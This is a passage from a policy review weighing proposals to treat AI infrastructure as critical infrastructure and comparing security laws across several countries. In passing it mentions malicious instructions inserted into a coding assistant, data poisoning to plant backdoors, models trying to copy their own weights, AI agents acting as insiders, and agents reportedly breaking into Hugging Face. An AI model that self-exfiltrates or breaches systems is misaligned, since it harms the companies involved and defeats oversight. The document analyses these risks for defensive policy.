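- Its disruption would have debilitating effects on national security, the economy, public health or safety.
- Existing rules and institutions don't adequately manage its risks.
- It would benefit from the coordination that comes with the status.

For the first test, Kelly and Maksimov define the sector as the organisations and facilities whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy and run AI. They divide it into "brains" (models and software), "brawn" (data centres), "building blocks" (chips) and "benefit delivery" (the services through which customers use AI). Ordinary power stations and telephone networks stay in their own sectors, but equipment built specifically for AI moves into the new one. The definition is workable, but a substation that serves both a data centre and a nearby town could have two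 lead agencies, each of which might expect the other to protect it.

The second test gets the most evidence. A 2024 Ernst & Young survey found that 64 per cent of federal employees used AI at least several times a week. The armed forces use AI for logistics and targeting, banks use it to detect fraud, and power companies use it to predict faults. Much software now contains AI-written code, although Kelly and Maksimov caution that the companies reporting the highest shares have a commercial reason to report high figures.

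Their best example is Amazon Q, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version, and they failed only because the attacker made a syntax error. The case shows how one tampered AI product could reach many organisations at once.

Most of the other evidence shows that people use AI, not that they can't manage without it. A civil servant who drafts letters with a chatbot can write them herself if it stops working, but a bank that loses its AI fraud detection must either delay legitimate payments or let fraudulent ones through. To show that a disruption would be debilitating, Kelly and Maksimov would need to list functions like fraud detection and say how long each could run without AI.

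Some of the paper's examples also don't fit its argument. Kelly and Maksimov say that AI is especially fragile because a handful of companies make the foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. But they report that banks have relied on AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, and that energy researchers have long analysed grid data with machine learning. Those older systems can't have depended on today's foundation models. An attack on one leading AI company might therefore leave many of the services in the paper unaffected.

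On the third test, the paper has to explain why AI should succeed where other candidates failed. CISA had proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biology), but President Biden added neither when he renewed the list in 2024. Kelly and Maksimov conclude that he left out space because other agencies already regulated it, and the bioeconomy because the dangers to it weren't distinctive. They argue that AI has no comparable regulator and faces unusual dangers such as poisoned training data and stolen weights.

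This is probably the weakest step in the paper. The officials it quotes gave a different reason for rejecting space, which was that space was already part of so many other sectors that a separate one didn't "make sense". Kelly and Maksimov's main argument for AI is that it is part of everything else. An official who accepted the 2024 reasoning could conclude from the paper that each existing sector should look after its own AI. That would work badly for model weights, which don't belong to any hospital or power company, so there is still a good case for giving somebody responsibility for the leading developers, though it is narrower than the case for a whole new sector.

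On the fourth test, the paper argues that a company's protection "stops at the firm's perimeter". An AI company can see suspicious accounts on its own service but not the same customer's accounts elsewhere, so sharing information should help. But some sharing already happens without the new status, as the joint advisory on distillation showed in September.

Kelly and Maksimov want the president to create the sector by memorandum and give it a lead agency. That agency would then:

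- set security standards with other agencies and companies
- identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage
- coordinate federal powers and finance to secure supply chains and speed up construction

They also ask for intelligence estimates of the risks, which the government would share with companies where the law allows. They want Congress to create a task force to inspect data centres' physical, cyber and personnel security, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to pay for new security technology. These requests are mostly sensible, and several, including the inspections and the research money, don't depend on whether AI is a sector.

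### Continuity of compute

In the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (June 2026), Courtney Manning and four co-authors call for the status to apply only to data centres, and mainly to the largest. They argue that government agencies are handing important decisions to AI systems, which run in data centres, so an interruption at a data centre could stop a vital national function.

There is some good evidence for the first step. The federal government's inventory lists more than 440 "high-impact" uses, where an AI system's output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects citizens or national security. Other figures are less well supported. Manning and her co-authors write that more than 90 per cent of federal workers use AI or plan to, but the headline of their source, a Google blog post, is about the share of federal agencies. An agency counts as a user even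 if most of its staff never use the software. They also claim that 60 per cent of infrastructure operators have adopted AI, citing an article headlined "Safety-critical industries wary about using AI for cybersecurity".

To show the threat, defence researchers rely heavily on examples of attacks on the utilities that data centres need. In February 2024, CISA reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years. The FBI identified about 200 victims, including a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the hackers stayed for ten months. In 2023, Iranian hackers broke into an industrial controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced staff to operate the system by hand.

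These intrusions are well documented, and they are probably better evidence of the danger to data centres than any scenario. A large data centre can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, often from a municipal utility with few IT staff. But the hackers weren't known to be targeting AI, and Aliquippa's staff kept the water running. Manning and her co-authors don't identify any American AI service that stopped because of an attack on its water or power.

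They estimate that the country needs at least $500 billion more for computing by 2030 than current plans provide, and $2 billion more for physical and cyber defences. The share for defence is:

2 / (500 + 2) = 0.004, or 0.4 per cent

The imbalance arises because the researchers count spare capacity as security. A fully fault-tolerant data centre duplicates everything, including power, cooling and AI hardware, and the most important work also needs a second site far away. They think there are too few data centres for this, because customers already occupy nearly all the available space.

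Building more data centres doesn't by itself create a reserve. A company that opens a new site will normally fill it with paying customers, leaving no spare machines if another site is attacked. Somebody has to pay for equipment to stand idle, or customers have to agree in advance whose work will stop in an emergency. Manning and her co-authors don't say who would pay, but they note that federal rules already require cloud companies to provide backup capacity for the government's most important systems, so the gap is mostly in private industry and the states.

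More data centres could also make the power supply less reliable, one of the dangers the report describes. Manning and her co-authors cite a forecast that seven of 13 large American grid regions will fall below their critical safety margins by 2030. In December 2025, PJM, the grid operator that serves Virginia and Pennsylvania, failed to secure enough power for 2027 and 2028, falling about 6.6 gigawatts short of the reserve it needs. Data centres accounted for about 97 per cent of the expected growth in demand. The plan therefore works only if new power stations and lines arrive before the new data centres. Manning and her co-authors call for faster permits for power projects, but they also say recent federal reforms are unlikely to shorten the waiting lists within three years.

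Its other recommendations are cheaper and better supported. CISA would publish minimum security standards, large data centres would have to report incidents, and Congress would permanently renew a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. The agencies responsible for water, energy and communications would map what data centres depend on and jointly test those connections. Each agency now looks after its own sector, which leaves gaps an attacker could exploit.

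### Could CISA do the job?

Both proposals rely on CISA. Maksimov told Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, that the agency already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that cross several of them. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 and that the president's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs. The agency has since planned to hire more than 300 people. Mark Montgomery (2026), who co-wrote the 2023 report that called for space to be designated a critical infrastructure sector, told a House subcommittee in April that CISA was working at less than half its capacity.

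CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, says the agency is ready to grow and will be "ruthless" in prioritising the risks of physical damage from cyberattacks (Federal News Network, *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD*, 2026). He has also said that CISA is shifting its focus from broad sectors to the assets that enemies are most likely to attack (GovCIO Media, *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*). A seventeenth sector covering everything from chip design to chatbots would go against that trend. A list of the 20 or 30 most important data centres and developers would fit it much better, and both papers contain the beginnings of one.

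The status might also bring less power than its supporters expect. Manning and her co-authors write that each sector's lead agency has authority to set minimum security requirements. But *Critical Infrastructure*, a Congressional Research Service report, describes CISA's role across the 16 sectors as leading voluntary partnerships. Kelly and Maksimov are more careful, asking Congress to give the government power to set baselines. The Congressional Research Service adds that observers disagree about how well the partnerships work, and that in 2025 the Trump administration eliminated the previous legal framework for confidential meetings with companies.

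Compulsory incident reports are the most concrete benefit in both papers, but they depend on rules that weren't final when either paper appeared. In September 2026, lawyers still expected the government to finish those rules that autumn (Brown, Brown and White, 2026, *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*).

Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects leading AI models to get the status eventually, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. He told CyberScoop choosing a lead agency would start a turf war, as it did for space, because every department has to agree on who is in charge. The Commerce and Treasury departments already have larger roles in AI policy. He also said a newer programme, ANCHOR-CI, lets CISA call companies together quickly when a threat appears, which reduces the value of waiting for a new sector.

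### Theft as the main danger

In *America's Endangered AI* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Heiding and Inglis argue for secrecy because, they say, the United States is developing technology for its enemies to steal, as it did with telecoms and wind power. Chinese hackers broke into the Canadian company Nortel in 2004, and it declared bankruptcy in 2009. The Chinese company Sinovel stole American Superconductor's wind-turbine software in 2011, then sold turbines containing it in the United States.

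Heiding and Inglis also cite a catalogue of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024, and stress that the United States failed to protect its secrets in every one. We should expect this from a list of thefts, because it wouldn't include failed attacks. The catalogue is good evidence that China steals technology, but it can't show what share of attempts succeed or which defences work.

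The researchers group their remedies under chips, wires and humans. Chipmakers would check where their chips are, so that a chip's owner could shut it down if it left its permitted location. For the wires, the researchers propose monitoring what leaves the data centre, and rerunning a small sample of a model's answers on a trusted, isolated system to see whether the results match. No single employee would be able to reach the most important model weights.

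A small sample can be surprisingly effective. Suppose that a company rechecks 1 per cent of its answers at random and an intruder has altered 500 of them. The chance that the sample includes at least one is:

1 − 0.99^500 = 0.993

An intruder who needs to alter only one answer would avoid the check 99 times in 100, so the method is better at detecting long campaigns than single strikes. It is also harder than comparing two copies of a file, because an AI model can give different answers to the same question even when nobody has tampered with it.

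Heiding and Inglis want Congress to make AI a critical infrastructure sector so that CISA can enforce basic security rules and receive mandatory incident reports. They also admire Singapore and Australia for separating the people who help after an attack from the people who punish companies, since a company that fears punishment may hide a breach. These ideas conflict, because if CISA both enforces the rules and receives the reports, it combines the roles that Singapore and Australia keep separate. Congress could fix this by giving enforcement to another agency or by promising that nobody will use a report against the company that filed it.

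Their most dangerous recommendation is that the government declare large-scale theft of AI a strategic attack, to be answered with sanctions, prosecutions and, if necessary, disruption of the other country's infrastructure. This threat may deter some theft. But Ding's case showed how hard it can be to prove that a foreign government benefits from a theft, and a government that has promised to respond will feel pressure to act before it is sure.

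### The view from Australia

An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the problem for a country that buys most of its AI from abroad. It starts with the Gulf strikes and raises the question of which Australian defence and intelligence work runs on infrastructure owned by foreign companies. For Australia, the dependence that matters may be on friendly American suppliers, which are unlikely to sabotage anything but might put their own government's needs first in a crisis.

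The author calls on the government to find out what depends on foreign-owned infrastructure, assess honestly what AI infrastructure Australia needs to own, and update its rules so that data centres, undersea cables and power grids get as much attention as ports and railways. The author also criticises the plan to put Australia's top-secret cloud at undisclosed locations, because data centres are hard to hide, and warns that "location secrecy is not the same as resilience".

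The Lowy Institute article points out that large cloud companies can normally move work to another country when a site fails, but a government may have tied its secret systems so closely to particular buildings that it can't move them during a war. The American papers mostly leave out this problem, which may make it hardest to back up the work that most needs it.

Owning the infrastructure wouldn't solve this by itself, because Australia would still depend on imported chips, though it has more room than the Emirates for the distant backups that helped customers in the Gulf. The first demand, to find out what depends on what, is the most useful because it costs little and would show whether the second is worth the money.

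### What the methods can support

Most of these papers combine published sources with a few conversations. The American Security Project worked on its report with graduate researchers from Columbia University between February and June 2026, and four of the report's five authors were students. This may explain some slips, such as giving a law's expiry date as "September 31st". More seriously, the report says that 79 per cent of 97 data-centre markets face acute climate risks and presents this as a danger to American data centres, but the headline of its source says 79 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity.

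Interviews are good for finding problems that nobody has written about. Manning and her co-authors cite interviews with a former White House cyber official and the deputy mayor of a Norwegian town to support their claim that little research exists on the security of data centres' water supplies. Two interviews can make that claim plausible, but a literature search would be a better test.

Trade surveys measure how worried respondents are. In the same report, the share of data-centre professionals who call physical security a leading threat rose from 40 per cent in 2024 to 61 per cent. The increase may reflect more attacks, more news about attacks or more advertising by security companies, and the survey doesn't distinguish between these causes.

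Expert panels have the limits already seen in RAND's panel of 20, even when they are larger. More than 300 people attended the workshops behind the Federation of American Scientists' report on AI and global security, and those workshops have the same limits.

Scenarios, such as RAND's robot attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, can show that a chain of events is possible and where defenders could break it. But they easily make the chain seem more likely than it is, because each added detail makes the story more vivid even though it also makes it less likely, as one more thing has to happen.

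Researchers also draw analogies to industries that already have strict rules. Heiding and Inglis want binding security controls like those for nuclear sites and financial markets, and RAND researchers who study robots point to aviation. Nuclear security is a useful precedent for guarding a few valuable sites, but it is much less useful once an AI model has leaked, because thieves can copy the model without limit. Aviation regulators learned from decades of publicly investigated crashes. AI companies have had far fewer public investigations, which is a good argument for compulsory incident reports. Analogies can help policymakers decide what kind of institution to build, but not estimate how likely an attack is.

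The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking what evidence would challenge a proposal, and whether it would arrive in time to change course. Few of these papers identify such evidence. One good test for continuity of compute would be to switch off an AI service for an hour, with warning, and record what stopped. Companies already do this with other computer systems, and it would cost far less than a new data centre.

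### Who pays and who gains

Neither the Americans for Responsible Innovation paper nor the American Security Project report states who funded it, which makes possible conflicts of interest harder to judge. The Federation of American Scientists discloses its funder, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. Kelly and Maksimov rely in several places on *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a 2024 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The report's disclaimer says that the views aren't necessarily those of the US government or Microsoft, which suggests that some contributors worked for them.

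The proposals would benefit several groups, whatever the motives behind them. AI companies would get help that other sectors already receive, often free of charge, including threat intelligence and assistance after an attack, as Johnson reports. They might also get faster permits, and Heiding and Inglis propose reducing the legal liability of companies that adopt strict controls. Builders and power companies would gain most from $500 billion of extra computing. CISA would get a bigger role and a reason to ask for its staff to be restored, and security companies would gain new customers.

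Companies would take on burdens too, such as reporting incidents and perhaps letting inspectors in. A simple way to judge a proposal is to check whether the law that gives companies permits and protection from lawsuits also requires the reports and inspections. If companies get the benefits first, they will have less reason to accept the requirements.

### Objections

Some sceptics think the threats are inflated because AI itself is overhyped. The Federation of American Scientists calls this the "mirage" view and lists the distraction of policymakers among its concerns, but examines global risk largely through two other views that take AI's power more seriously. Some supporters of stronger security do exaggerate. SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* predicts that recovering from attacks 20 times a day will probably become normal.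 That prediction needs much better evidence than one breach at Hugging Face. Still, the drone strikes, Volt Typhoon and the tampered coding tool were real. The sceptics have a stronger case about consequences, because almost nobody has measured what would happen if AI services stopped.

Another complaint is that secrecy slows research, including safety research. Heiding and Inglis unintentionally lend this some support, because their evidence that AI infrastructure is weak comes from outsiders who found and published flaws: the security companies Wiz and Horizon3.ai, and the University of Toronto. If companies restricted access to their systems and stopped publishing, outsiders would find fewer flaws, and criminals or spies might find them first. The usual reply is that a company can let trusted testers in without publishing its weights or training methods. That works for testing one company's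 product, but it is a poor substitute for open research on questions that affect everyone, such as how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor.

Strict security may also concentrate power in a few companies. A large developer can afford shielded rooms and a staff of investigators, while a small one may have to close or sell itself. Manning and her co-authors themselves say that overlapping regulations already drive concentration and create single points of failure. Kelly and Maksimov see dependence on a handful of models as one of the main dangers, and a law that pushed more customers towards those models would increase that danger.

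Models that anyone can download avoid some of this dependence, and Hugging Face used open-source models to investigate its own breach. But The Cipher Brief notes that the Chinese military already uses American models of this kind. SC Media supports critical-infrastructure status but doesn't want it to become a "regulatory hammer". A reasonable compromise would apply the most expensive rules only to the few models whose theft would do serious harm, and let small developers follow ordinary good practice.

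In Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, former Pentagon official Colin Kahl criticises the American government for treating AI as a race with one finish line and one winner, and argues that neither the United States nor China can truly dominate the technology. According to *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, also in Foreign Affairs, the increasingly existential tone of the competition risks "geopolitical combustion". Talk of theft and sabotage can add to that risk, because each side sees the other's precautions as preparation for a fight.

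Talk of an AI race doesn't always lead to better security. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, used the need "to win the AI race" to justify exporting advanced chips to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Less than a year later, Iranian drones hit data centres in the Emirates. Advocates of security can fairly reply that securing a model threatens nobody, unlike a promise to disrupt China's infrastructure. The United States also has good reason to prefer defence and negotiation to threats, because it has the most to lose if attacks on data centres become normal. Its companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 10 per cent for Chinese companies, according to Kahl.

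The last objection is that ordinary failures cause more outages than enemies do. By number, this is very probably true. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers around the world, and the Lowy Institute article presents it as the accidental counterpart of the Gulf strikes. Security work can cause such failures. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group of large American companies, warned in November that changes meant to improve a system can interrupt it, and that companies are now making a great many changes (see Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*).

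Counting outages hides how long they last, however. Amazon's accidental outage in 2021 took five hours, while the one in the Gulf has lasted more than six months, or about 4,380 hours:

4,380 / 5 = 876

One region would have to suffer 876 accidents like the one in 2021 to lose as much time. The Gulf was a war zone, so this doesn't mean a data centre in Ohio should spend more on drone defence than on testing its software. Keeping backups in distant places and practising how to work without the system help against both attacks and accidents. A government that is unsure how seriously to take hostile states could start with those two measures, because they would be worth paying for even if no enemy ever attacked.

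## What have governments done?

Most government action on the security of AI infrastructure consists of advice, plans and unfinished rules. By late 2026, the European Union had a binding security duty for companies that make the most capable models, and the United States had passed a law that will impose one on companies supplying AI to its armed forces. Many older rules, such as those on foreign investment and data-centre outages, also affect AI, although lawmakers mostly wrote them to address other problems.

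### America's plan for high-security data centres

President Trump's administration set an ambitious goal in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the text that appears in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, the administration wrote that data centres running AI for the armed forces and spy agencies must be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". On RAND's scale that means OC5. The plan calls for new technical standards for these sites, and also recommends that agencies:

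- keep foreign adversaries' hardware and software out of American AI infrastructure, including its power and telecoms
- help leading developers protect their work from hackers and insiders
- set up a centre where companies and agencies share information about threats to AI
- agree with cloud companies that the Pentagon gets priority access to computing in a national emergency

The last item partly answers a question the American Security Project left open, which is whose work stops when there isn't enough computing for everyone. But the law firm Latham & Watkins points out that the plan is not formally binding, so no agency or company has to carry it out.

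The most visible result on data-centre standards is NIST's draft analysis, SP 800-239, which appeared a year later. It is voluntary, and NIST describes it as groundwork for future guidelines, but it could become compulsory for some companies. Mondaq notes that federal contractors already have to follow an earlier NIST catalogue of security controls because agencies wrote it into their procurement rules.

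The draft falls short of the plan because it covers AI data centres in general and leaves out their staff, buildings, power and cooling.

### The defence act for 2026

The strongest American security requirement for AI is in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces in full, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a framework for the physical and cyber security of the AI that the Pentagon acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft.

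The section protects model weights, source code, training data and the "methods and algorithms" behind a system. The framework must prioritize the most capable systems. Its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that given to national security systems, the government's term for its most sensitive military and intelligence networks.

The secretary must then require contractors to comply, by changing the defence procurement rules or taking similar action. Where feasible, the framework should extend the Pentagon's existing scheme for assessing contractors' cyber security, which Mondaq expects to apply to the whole defence industry. That would give the rules an outside check, which most of the voluntary measures lack.

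Section 1513 has some large gaps, though. Congress set no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report, which was due in June 2026. The secretary must also weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI development, which gives companies an argument against every expensive measure.

More importantly, the section covers only AI that the Pentagon acquires. A company may keep its best model for its own research, and the section would not cover that model. The draft SL5 standard is mainly meant to protect models of this kind. Contractors might still extend some of the protection to their other work, since they probably use many of the same methods and staff for both.

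Other parts of the act are narrower:

- The Pentagon had until 16 June 2026 to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security, covering threats such as tampered models and hostile prompts. It also owed Congress a report by 31 August on the gaps in its defences (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025)).
- The National Security Agency must write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to Lawfare.
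- By June 2027, the Pentagon must have a framework for assessing AI models that includes security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).
- The government may not use certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek's, according to the legal research group LawAI.

The Pentagon's report goes to the two armed services committees, and the act doesn't require anyone to publish it, so outsiders may never learn which gaps it describes.

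### What Congress might add

The bills for fiscal year 2027 focus more on incidents and AI agents. A subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a programme to report, track and fix flaws and incidents in the Pentagon's AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants security standards for the Pentagon's AI agents and a plan for building private data centres on military bases. A base's guards and fences would help protect a commercial data centre, but being on a base would also make it easier for an enemy to call the centre a military target.

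The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, has the fullest list of what counts as an "incident". The list includes stolen weights, poisoned data, a compromised supplier, a foreign government's attempt to use an insider, and a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company. Gillibrand introduced the bill on 2 June, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

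None of these proposals had become law by mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the 2027 act before Democrats took control of both chambers, and that it was divided over defence spending and Iran.

The administration has also asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Ownership would simplify security in one way, because the government could set the rules for its own buildings without regulating anyone. But Congress hadn't approved the money.

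### Screening owners, suppliers and customers

The United States has many more binding rules about who may own, supply or use a data centre. WilmerHale describes several that developers have to consider:

- The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, can review foreign investment in data centres. It can also review land purchases near listed military sites and certain ports.
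- The Justice Department's Data Security Program limits access to sensitive data by people and companies linked to countries such as China and Russia.
- Export controls restrict who can get advanced chips, so data-centre companies need to check who their customers are and what they use the chips for.

The Federal Communications Commission's ban on new foreign equipment works in a similar way. In July 2026, the commission restricted robots and foreign-made power inverters, which convert the current from solar panels and batteries.

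These rules deal with real routes of attack. The Chinese-owned site near the Wyoming missile base, for example, had to close after a CFIUS review. But the rules are mainly about nationality. A data centre with American owners, pumps and tenants could comply with all of them and still have the manufacturer's default password on its cooling system. The Data Security Program covers personal and government data, so it might apply to medical records in a training set but not to the weights of the model trained on them. Even with these rules, a company in a shared building may not know who its neighbours are.

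The US government hasn't used its critical-infrastructure powers to set security requirements for AI data centres. AI still wasn't a designated critical-infrastructure sector in August 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. A 2024 memorandum from President Biden treated data centres as an important part of American infrastructure, but Lee found in the New America report that it led to no separate security requirements for AI data centres. President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum in March 2025.

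California has gone further than the federal government on the security of model weights. Since January 2026, state law has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The companies choose the level of protection. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

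### Britain

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside water and energy. The change gave data-centre companies a dedicated government team and more help in emergencies, but imposed no new legal duties on them.

The duties are in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. As introduced, it covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. If a rack of AI chips draws 100 kilowatts, the lower threshold is:

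1,000 / 100 = 10 racks

Almost any commercial AI data centre would therefore be large enough for the bill to cover. Its operator would have to take proportionate security measures, warn the authorities within 24 hours of a serious incident and send a full report within 72 hours. For the most serious failures, it could be fined up to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ministers could also order an operator to act if national security were at risk. Most of these duties would apply only once further regulations were made after the bill became law.

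The bill does more to protect a data centre's service than the AI models stored there. It places duties on the data centre's operator, who may not know what tenants keep on their servers. If an AI company's employee copied a model from a rented server, the operator might have nothing to report.

### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required any developer that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

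The act doesn't define "adequate". Under a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, each company names the attackers it intends to stop. The list must include insiders, outside hackers who don't work for states, and any other attackers the company expects. The code also mentions models that might try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. A company that doesn't expect a state to attack could therefore set a target well below SL5. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, although the act still applies to it.

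The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That month it sent companies requests for information about their security practices. This is an early step, but the Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer, so the replies could be better evidence of the leading laboratories' security levels than informal guesses. However, the Commission has good reason to keep the details secret.

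A separate EU law, the NIS2 Directive, covers data-centre companies. They must manage risks to their networks and the physical surroundings, and give an early warning within 24 hours of a serious incident. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline.

### China

China has had binding rules for longer. Lee notes that its 2016 Cybersecurity Law required data centres to protect themselves against domestic and foreign threats. Under the scheme that implements the law, which the police supervise, operators sort their systems into five levels by how much harm a failure would do. Systems at the third level and above need regular tests by approved assessors. Amendments to the law that took effect in January 2026 added a general article on AI, which supports AI research and computing infrastructure and calls for closer monitoring of risks.

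China also has detailed guidance on training data. A technical document from 2024 tells developers not to use a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes a lot of forbidden political speech. This would do little against a careful poisoner. If a website has a million pages and 250 are poisoned, the poisoned share is:

250 / 1,000,000 = 0.00025, or 0.025 per cent

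That is 200 times below the limit, even if the reviewers recognised every poisoned page.

China's strict supervision might not reassure a foreign company, because the authorities that check the company's security may also be able to demand its help under the intelligence laws that worry American researchers.

### Other allies and NATO

Australia's critical-infrastructure law covers some companies that store or process data for the government or other essential services. These companies must plan for hacking, physical attacks, disloyal staff and problems with suppliers, and must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. The law covers a broader set of threats than most AI rules do, but Australia wrote it for data storage in general, and it sets no special standard for AI models.

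NATO's members agreed in June 2025 that by 2035 they would spend up to 1.5 per cent of their national income each year on things such as protecting critical infrastructure and defending networks. Some of that money could pay for air defence or backup sites for cloud services. But the pledge doesn't mention data centres, and each government can choose what to protect.

### Who must act, against whom, and who checks

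| Measure | Legal force | Who must act | Which attacker | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act, Section 1513 | Law, but contractors are bound only once procurement rules change | Companies that develop or host AI for the Pentagon | The most capable, for the most capable systems | Probably the Pentagon's existing scheme for contractors |
| US screening rules | Binding | Investors, importers, chip sellers and holders of sensitive data | Foreign governments acting through owners, suppliers or customers | Several federal agencies |
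| NIST's draft | Voluntary | Nobody | Any, without ranking | Nobody |
| British bill | Needs further regulations | Operators of all but the smallest data centres | Any, and accidents | Ofcom, the communications regulator, with the technology department |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Developers of the most capable models | Mostly the company's choice | The Commission's AI Office |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Binding through national laws | Data-centre companies | Any, and accidents | National authorities |
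| China's Cybersecurity Law | Binding | Network operators, including data centres | Domestic and foreign | Police and approved assessors |

The American and European rules on models are almost opposites. Section 1513 addresses the strongest attackers but applies to the narrowest group of companies, because it covers only AI that the Pentagon acquires. The EU's AI Act exempts AI that is only for military use. It covers nearly all the leading developers but does not require them to be able to stop an attack by a state.

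Most of these rules also cover either the data center or the model. If an AI company rents space in a European data center, the data center's operator answers to a national authority and the AI company answers to the European Commission. An attack through a shared management network could involve both companies, and each might assume that the other had secured the network.

### Threats without a binding rule

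| Threat | Nearest binding rule | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | EU AI Act | A required level of protection against states |
| Theft of ideas | Section 1513 | Contract terms, and any cover for purely civilian work |
| Distillation | None of those above | A duty to detect it or check who customers are |
| Poisoned training data | Section 1513 | Contract terms, and a reliable way to find the poison |
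| Tampered parts | Import bans based on country of origin | A duty to inspect parts from approved countries |
| Armed attack | General duties to prepare for physical dangers | A decision about who defends a commercial site |
| AI agents as insiders | EU AI Act | Limits on what access a company may give its agents |
| Hijacked robots | American ban on new foreign models | Security standards for robots made in America |

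Almost every country has laws against theft and hacking, but these laws punish the attacker and don't require the victim to have secured anything. They are also of little use against a foreign state, or an employee whose home government won't extradite him.

The most serious gap is probably that none of these measures requires a company with a purely commercial model to withstand the best state hackers. The EU could change this by deciding that "adequate" protection means something like SL4 for the most capable models. But experts disagree about what SL4 should contain, and a regulator can't easily fine a company for failing to meet a standard that nobody has tested.

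Distillation would be easier to regulate. Governments could make AI companies verify large customers, much as banks do. These checks would inconvenience honest customers, and copiers could still get access through companies that pass them. So far, the White House has only told federal agencies, in its April 2026 memorandum, to share information with companies and discuss countermeasures.

The gap on armed attack may be partly deliberate. A company can put its backups in another region, but it can't run an air-defence system, and in the United States private companies generally may not shoot down drones. A rule making data-centre owners responsible for stopping missiles would therefore be pointless. Governments could instead decide which sites their armed forces will defend and tell the owners of the undefended sites, who could then decide whether to build elsewhere.
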